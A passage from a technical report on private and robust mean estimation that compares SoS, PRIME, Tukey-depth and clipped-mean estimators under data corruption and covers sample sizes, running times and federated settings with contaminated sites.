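Computing the SoS score requires solving a large program. Its unknowns are one w_i and one vector x′_i for each record, plus a d × d matrix that expresses the covariance condition. For 100 records in two dimensions, there are 304 unknowns. The table needs an entry for every product of up to six of them, which is about 1.2 trillion numbers, or over nine terabytes. For 10,000 records in 100 dimensions, it would need about 10³³ entries. The random walk evaluates scores repeatedly, and each evaluation requires solving a program of this size. Exploiting the program's symmetries could shrink it, but by far too little for datasets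 like those in this report's examples.

Asi and colleagues leave open whether a general method could turn any efficient robust estimator into an efficient private one. Such a method could use a filter as θ̂ and avoid the large programs. At the same time as Hopkins and colleagues, Daniel Alabi, Pravesh Kothari and three colleagues designed efficient private and robust algorithms for normal data. Their algorithms need more records than those of Hopkins and colleagues, by factors polynomial in 1/α, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

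The methods of Brown and colleagues and of *A Fast Algorithm for Adaptive Private Mean Estimation* are faster, but Hopkins and colleagues point out that both rely on a notion of stability that differs from robustness to corruption. Work on SoS methods has mainly extended what polynomial-time algorithms can achieve. Hopkins and colleagues expected their approach to work for linear regression too, and in 2025 *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* achieved the corresponding sample size for that problem.

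## Choose a defence for a given dimension, sample size and privacy budget

Private filtering needs a very large number of records, and counting needs more computing power than most analysts have. Whether either is usable depends on a few facts that the analyst can write down before touching the data:

- the largest corrupted fraction η that seems plausible;
- the shape of the honest data: normal, sub-Gaussian, or only bounded in covariance;
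- the covariance, if an outside source supplies it;
- a bound R on the length of the true mean, if there is one;
- the target error α, and the privacy parameters ε and δ;
- the time and memory available.

### Rule methods out in order

1. Compare the target with the error that no amount of data removes. For normal data at η = 0.05, the tail swap shifts a covariance-based estimate by 0.22. Such a method cannot promise a total error of 0.1, even with a billion records.
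2. Calculate the exposure of the clipped noisy mean, which is 2η times the clipping radius. If the analyst can tolerate it, no further defence is necessary. With a radius of √d + 2 and a tolerance of 0.3, the clipped mean is good enough up to about 22,000 dimensions at η = 0.001 and up to 169 at η = 0.01. At η = 0.05 it is good enough only in one dimension.
3. Cross out every method whose theorem does not apply. PRIME gives only approximate DP, and its proof stops at some η below 0.1. It also needs a known covariance, as does the sum-of-squares (SoS) estimator with error of order η.
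4. Cross out methods that will not run on the available machines.
5. For whatever is left, calculate the privacy noise at the actual n, then run the dimension sweep with half-aligned records.

An unknown bound on the mean is easier to work around than an unknown covariance. Hopkins and colleagues suggest first locating the mean to within a distance of order d with an approximate-DP procedure, then running their pure-DP estimator around that point. The combination satisfies approximate DP. If the covariance is unknown, the sampling term rises to d²/α², which at α = 0.05 is 4 million records for d = 100 and 40 billion for d = 10,000.

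### The methods side by side

The table omits constants and most logarithms. Its sample sizes come from Hopkins and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Ramsay, and Brown and Zakynthinou's *Tukey Depth Mechanisms for Practical Private Mean Estimation* (2025). In the PRIME rows, η replaces α because the filter's accuracy depends on the corrupted fraction it is set to handle. For the balloon mean, ρ is the zero-concentrated privacy parameter.

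| Method | Honest data | Error from false records | Records needed | Running time | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped noisy mean | Sub-Gaussian, rough location known | η√d | d/α² + d·√log(1/δ)/(αε) | nd | Approximate |
| Balloon mean | Elliptical with finite variance, covariance known | √(dη) | d/(α²·min(ρ, 1)) | d³ + nd² | Zero-concentrated |
| PRIME | Sub-Gaussian, covariance known | η√log(1/η) | d/η² + d^(3/2)·log(1/δ)/(ηε) | d³ + nd² | Approximate |
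| PRIME-HT | Covariance at most 1 in every direction | √η | d^(3/2)·log(1/δ)/(ηε) | Polynomial | Approximate |
| SoS for heavy tails | Covariance at most 1 in every direction | √η | d/(α²ε) + d·log(R)/ε | Polynomial, huge programs | Pure |
| SoS | Sub-Gaussian, covariance known | η | d/α² + d/(αε) + d·log(R)/ε | Polynomial, huge programs | Pure |
| SoS with refusal | Sub-Gaussian, covariance known | η | d/α² + d/(αε) + log(1/δ)/ε | Polynomial, huge programs | Approximate |
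| Restricted Tukey depth | Normal, covariance unknown | η, relative to the spread | d/α² + d/(αε) + log(1/δ)/ε | n^O(d²) | Approximate |

Hopkins and colleagues rate the robustness of each private estimator in their comparison. "Optimal" means that the estimator tolerates a corrupted fraction of order α, up to logarithmic factors. All the exponential-time estimators for many dimensions are rated optimal. Among the polynomial-time estimators, PRIME and the two SoS estimators for known covariance are also rated optimal, but the iterated clipped mean, the undefended baseline in PRIME's experiments, is rated "No". The SoS estimator for heavy-tailed data, which Samuel Hopkins, Gautam Kamath and Mahbod Majid published in 2022, is rated suboptimal because it tolerates only a corrupted fraction of order α².

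### Two cases at 5 percent corruption

Take η = α = 0.05, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and ignore constants and the remaining logarithms.

| Term | Where it arises | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/α² | Sampling error | 40,000 | 4 million |
| d/(αε) | Privacy, for SoS and Tukey depth | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| d·√log(1/δ)/(αε) | Privacy, for the clipped noisy mean | 7,400 | 740,000 |
| d^(3/2)·log(1/δ)/(αε) | Privacy, for PRIME | 276,000 | 276 million |

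At both d = 100 and d = 10,000, privacy adds about 5 percent to the number of records the SoS estimators need to control sampling error. PRIME's privacy term is 7 times its sampling term at d = 100 and 69 times at d = 10,000. At d = 100 that term is 276,000 records, which a hospital network might gather. At d = 10,000 the number of records is equal to about four-fifths of the population of the United States.

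The clipped noisy mean looks cheap in this table because its terms describe honest data only and leave out the shift from colluding records.

These numbers are too rough to use for deciding how much data to collect. Extrapolating from PRIME's experiments gave about ten million records at d = 100, and the SoS programs are too large to run at either dimension. The target α also covers only the error that more data can remove, and the error caused by false records is additional.

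The terms are more reliable for showing how the required number of records scales than for giving the exact number. Quadrupling the dimension raises PRIME's privacy term eightfold and the other terms fourfold. Halving ε doubles every privacy term that contains it. Tightening δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ has a smaller effect, raising PRIME's privacy term by half.

### When there are too few records

Collecting more records helps PRIME, whose noise falls as 1/n, but it does not make a clipped mean less vulnerable to poisoning unless a smaller fraction of the new records is poisoned than of the old ones.

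Reducing the dimension can help much more. Suppose public data show that 100 combinations of the 10,000 measurements capture nearly everything of interest. Estimating only those cuts PRIME's privacy term by a factor of 1,000 and the clipped mean's exposure by a factor of about 10. The analyst has to choose the combinations from public sources or use part of the privacy budget to choose them, and loses any part of the mean that lies outside them. Splitting the measurements into 100 blocks and estimating each separately does not have the same effect, because one false record can corrupt every block.

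A theorem of Chen and colleagues shows that knowing the covariance can reduce the number of records needed. Their pure-DP estimators match the best possible sampling error, including its constant, and the leading privacy term depends on the sum of the standard deviations along the principal directions instead of on d. If 10 directions have standard deviation 1 and the other 9,990 have 0.01, that sum is about 110. At α = 0.05, the privacy term drops from 200,000 records to 2,200, and the sampling term from 4 million to 4,400. A separate requirement of order d·log(R/α)/ε remains, which is about 76,000 records at R = 100. The theorem assumes that no records are poisoned, and the polynomial-time version relies on SoS, so for now the result mainly supports dropping or shrinking the narrow directions by hand.

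An analyst who accepts a larger error also needs fewer records. For example, an analyst who expects 1 percent corruption could set PRIME's filter for 5 percent. At d = 100, this reduces the privacy term from 1.4 million records to 276,000 but loosens the error guarantee from about 0.02 to 0.09, ignoring constants.

The last resort is the ordinary private mean, as Liu and colleagues advise. With 50,000 records in 100 dimensions and a clipping radius of 12 around a good centre, the clipped noisy mean is off by about 0.05 on honest data. If 5 percent of the records are false, half-aligned records shift it by 0.35, and the strongest attack on normal data shifts it by 0.70. PRIME would add a noise vector about 34 units long at this sample size, judging by its noise of 1.7 at a million records. The ordinary mean is therefore the better estimate even under attack, and it stays better well past a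 million records.

But it gives up the robustness guarantee. The only worst-case bound left is the exposure, which is 1.2 here and about 10 at d = 10,000. A reader who sees only "ε = 1" beside the published mean cannot know this, so the analyst should publish the exposure with the estimate, for example as "up to 0.24 of additional error for every 1 percent of false records". This uses no additional privacy budget if the radius is public or came from a private computation. If that much error is too much for the intended use, it is sensible not to publish. The analyst should make this choice from n, d and ε before running the filter.

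### What the practical estimators prove

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 offer private estimators that run on ordinary computers. The papers differ considerably in what they prove about false records.

Brown and Zakynthinou implemented an estimator based on Tukey depth that previously existed only in theory. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of records on one side of any hyperplane through it. The estimator uses the exponential mechanism to draw a deep point privately, as in the one-dimensional median example. One version draws from a fixed box and satisfies pure DP. The restricted version needs no box, satisfies approximate DP, and sometimes returns no answer. An analyst working in 100 dimensions would want the restricted version's guarantee. For normal data with unknown covariance, its accuracy theorem still holds, with only a change of constant, when a fraction α of the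 records is corrupted.

The implementation is too slow for high-dimensional data. On a 2019 laptop, computing exact depth took 376 seconds for 2,000 records in two dimensions and more than ten minutes for 100 records in four. A faster variant, which checks only 30 random directions, took about four minutes for 500 records in five dimensions and more than ten minutes for 1,000.

Brown and Zakynthinou also ran a single trial in ten dimensions, using random walks to estimate volumes instead of computing them exactly. The error due to privacy was comparable to the sampling error once n reached about 75d. However, the privacy of the release depends on the walks running long enough, and existing proofs for this type of walk require more than 10¹⁰·d³ steps, or 10¹³ here. Brown and Zakynthinou state that nobody has proved the trial private, so an analyst who needs a DP guarantee cannot use this method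 yet.

In high dimensions, if the method checks only a small multiple of d random directions, some points roughly η√(d/log d) from the centre still lie within about η of it in every direction checked. The corruption theorem covers exact depth, so the random variant would need its own theorem. In the published corruption test, the depth mechanisms were much less sensitive to the corrupted share than COINPRESS was. But that test used two dimensions, where √d is only 1.4, so it can't show how well random directions work in high dimensions.

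Brown and Zakynthinou think depth mechanisms may be the only feasible choice for small datasets when there is no good prior idea of location or scale. That seems right in two to five dimensions.

*Improved subsample-and-aggregate via the private modified winsorized mean* (Ramsay and Spicker, 2025) covers the case of one measurement per record. Its estimator uses half the records to find two extreme quantiles privately, clips the other half to that range, and adds noise to their average. There are versions for pure and zero-concentrated differential privacy. If the variance σ² is finite, corrupting a fraction η of the records adds an error of order σ√η, which is the best possible rate. The proof requires clipping a share of at least 16η at each end, and that share must stay below one half, so the result holds only for η up to about 3 percent.

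They designed it for subsample-and-aggregate, a scheme that computes a statistic on many separate groups of records and combines the results privately. Grouping increases the corrupted fraction. If 5 percent of records are false and each group holds ten, about 40 percent of the groups contain at least one false record. The statistic computed inside each group therefore has to be robust as well, as their analysis confirms.

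In one study with fewer than 1,000 records, the multivariate private estimators that could be computed did worse than one-dimensional estimators applied to each coordinate. Estimating each coordinate separately is therefore useful for small, honest datasets. Under corruption, however, an error of √η in each coordinate adds up to √(dη), which is 1 at η = 0.01 and d = 100, and the coordinates must also share the privacy budget. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) notes that the same limitation appears without privacy. A multivariate trimmed mean achieves the optimal rate but has no known polynomial-time implementation.

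In an earlier paper, *Differentially private projection-depth-based medians*, Ramsay and Spicker (2023) score candidates by their largest standardised distance in any direction, as Liu, Kong and Oh do, but allow other estimates of the centre and spread. The method does not require finite moments, so it can handle data too heavy-tailed to have a mean. Ramsay and Spicker prove a different kind of guarantee, that the private median does not break down under contamination as long as the one-dimensional location and scale estimates it uses do not.

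An estimator breaks down when an adversary can push its estimate arbitrarily far. An estimator that avoids this can still be badly wrong. The coordinate-wise median, for example, withstands nearly 50 percent corruption without breaking down, but colluding records shift it by η√d. A breakdown result is therefore too weak by itself for a release with a target error. If the data fail the method's private test, the analyst gets no estimate but has still used the privacy budget.

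Ramsay's balloon mean is the most convenient of these methods at moderate dimensions, but it is weak against collusion. Ramsay writes that, to her knowledge, no existing algorithm fully combines the best dependence on contamination, strong privacy and computational efficiency. For sub-Gaussian data with known covariance, the SoS estimator of Hopkins and colleagues does so in theory, up to logarithmic factors. Ramsay's statement is still true if "efficient" means that an analyst can run the algorithm at d = 100.

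### Data held at several sites

False records often arrive together because a whole hospital or firm is compromised or has miscalibrated its instruments. If a trusted analyst pools the records, the earlier calculations still apply, but η must be calculated from records rather than sites. One false site with 30 percent of the records exceeds the corruption that PRIME's theorem allows, even if the other 99 sites are honest. Group privacy does not help, because it extends a per-record guarantee to only a handful of records and a site may hold thousands.

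Keeping track of which records came from which site can make the problem easier. Ng, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination*, study sites that never share raw data and send only private summaries. Each site is false with probability η, and a false site's records may follow any joint distribution. They estimate a single mean. Write m for the number of records at each site, and suppose that the honest data have a bounded v-th moment. Then the unavoidable error from false sites is of order

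max{ (η/m)^(1−1/v), η/√m }.

The first expression reflects attacks hidden in the tails of the data, and the second reflects attacks in the bulk. When v is above 2, the second expression dominates once η exceeds about m^(1−v/2).

If 5 percent of 200 sites are false and each site holds 5,000 records, the error is of order 0.05/√5,000 ≈ 0.0007 when four moments are bounded, and about 0.003 when only the variance is finite. If the same number of false records were scattered among all the sites, the error for normal data would be of order 0.05. The error is smaller when whole sites are false because an honest site's average of m records varies by only about 1/√m, so a false site can shift its average only slightly before it stands out.

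The estimator works in two stages. In the first, the sites vote privately on where the mean lies. Each vote changes smoothly with the data, so one person's record cannot flip it. With equal sites, the total error is the sum of the error from privacy and the error from contamination. For normal data, the procedure also adapts to η, which the analyst seldom knows.

The model assumes that a site with corrupted data still runs the privacy mechanism correctly, but in practice a hostile site could send any summary. The theory also covers only one measurement. Applying it separately to 100 measurements would leave each with a privacy budget of ε/100 under basic composition, and the errors from false sites would again combine to √d times the error in one coordinate.

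For sites that differ in size or privacy budget, Ng and colleagues group similar sites together and show that, for normal data, the most informative group alone determines the best possible error, up to logarithmic factors. Sometimes an optimal estimate uses only a tiny share of the records. The best group for privacy may not be the best for resisting contamination, so requiring both can cause a larger error than either requirement would separately.

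Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, reach a similar conclusion without privacy, for records whose corruption rates the analyst knows at least roughly. Let N(t) be the number of records with a corruption rate of at most t. For normal data in d dimensions, discarding everything above the best threshold gives a squared error of order

min over t of [ d/N(t) + t² ].

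This is provably optimal up to a factor of √d in the squared error. Suppose the data have 100 dimensions, and well-audited hospitals supply 100,000 records with 1 percent corrupted, while other hospitals supply 900,000 with 10 percent corrupted. Using all the records gives an error of about 0.10, while using only those from the audited hospitals gives 0.03.

Dropping the 900,000 records also helps a clipped noisy mean with a radius of 12. It cuts the exposure from 2.2 to 0.24, although it raises the length of the privacy noise from 0.0013 to 0.013 and the sampling error from 0.01 to 0.03. The analyst should choose sites based on audits or past performance, because inspecting their current records to choose them would use part of the privacy budget.
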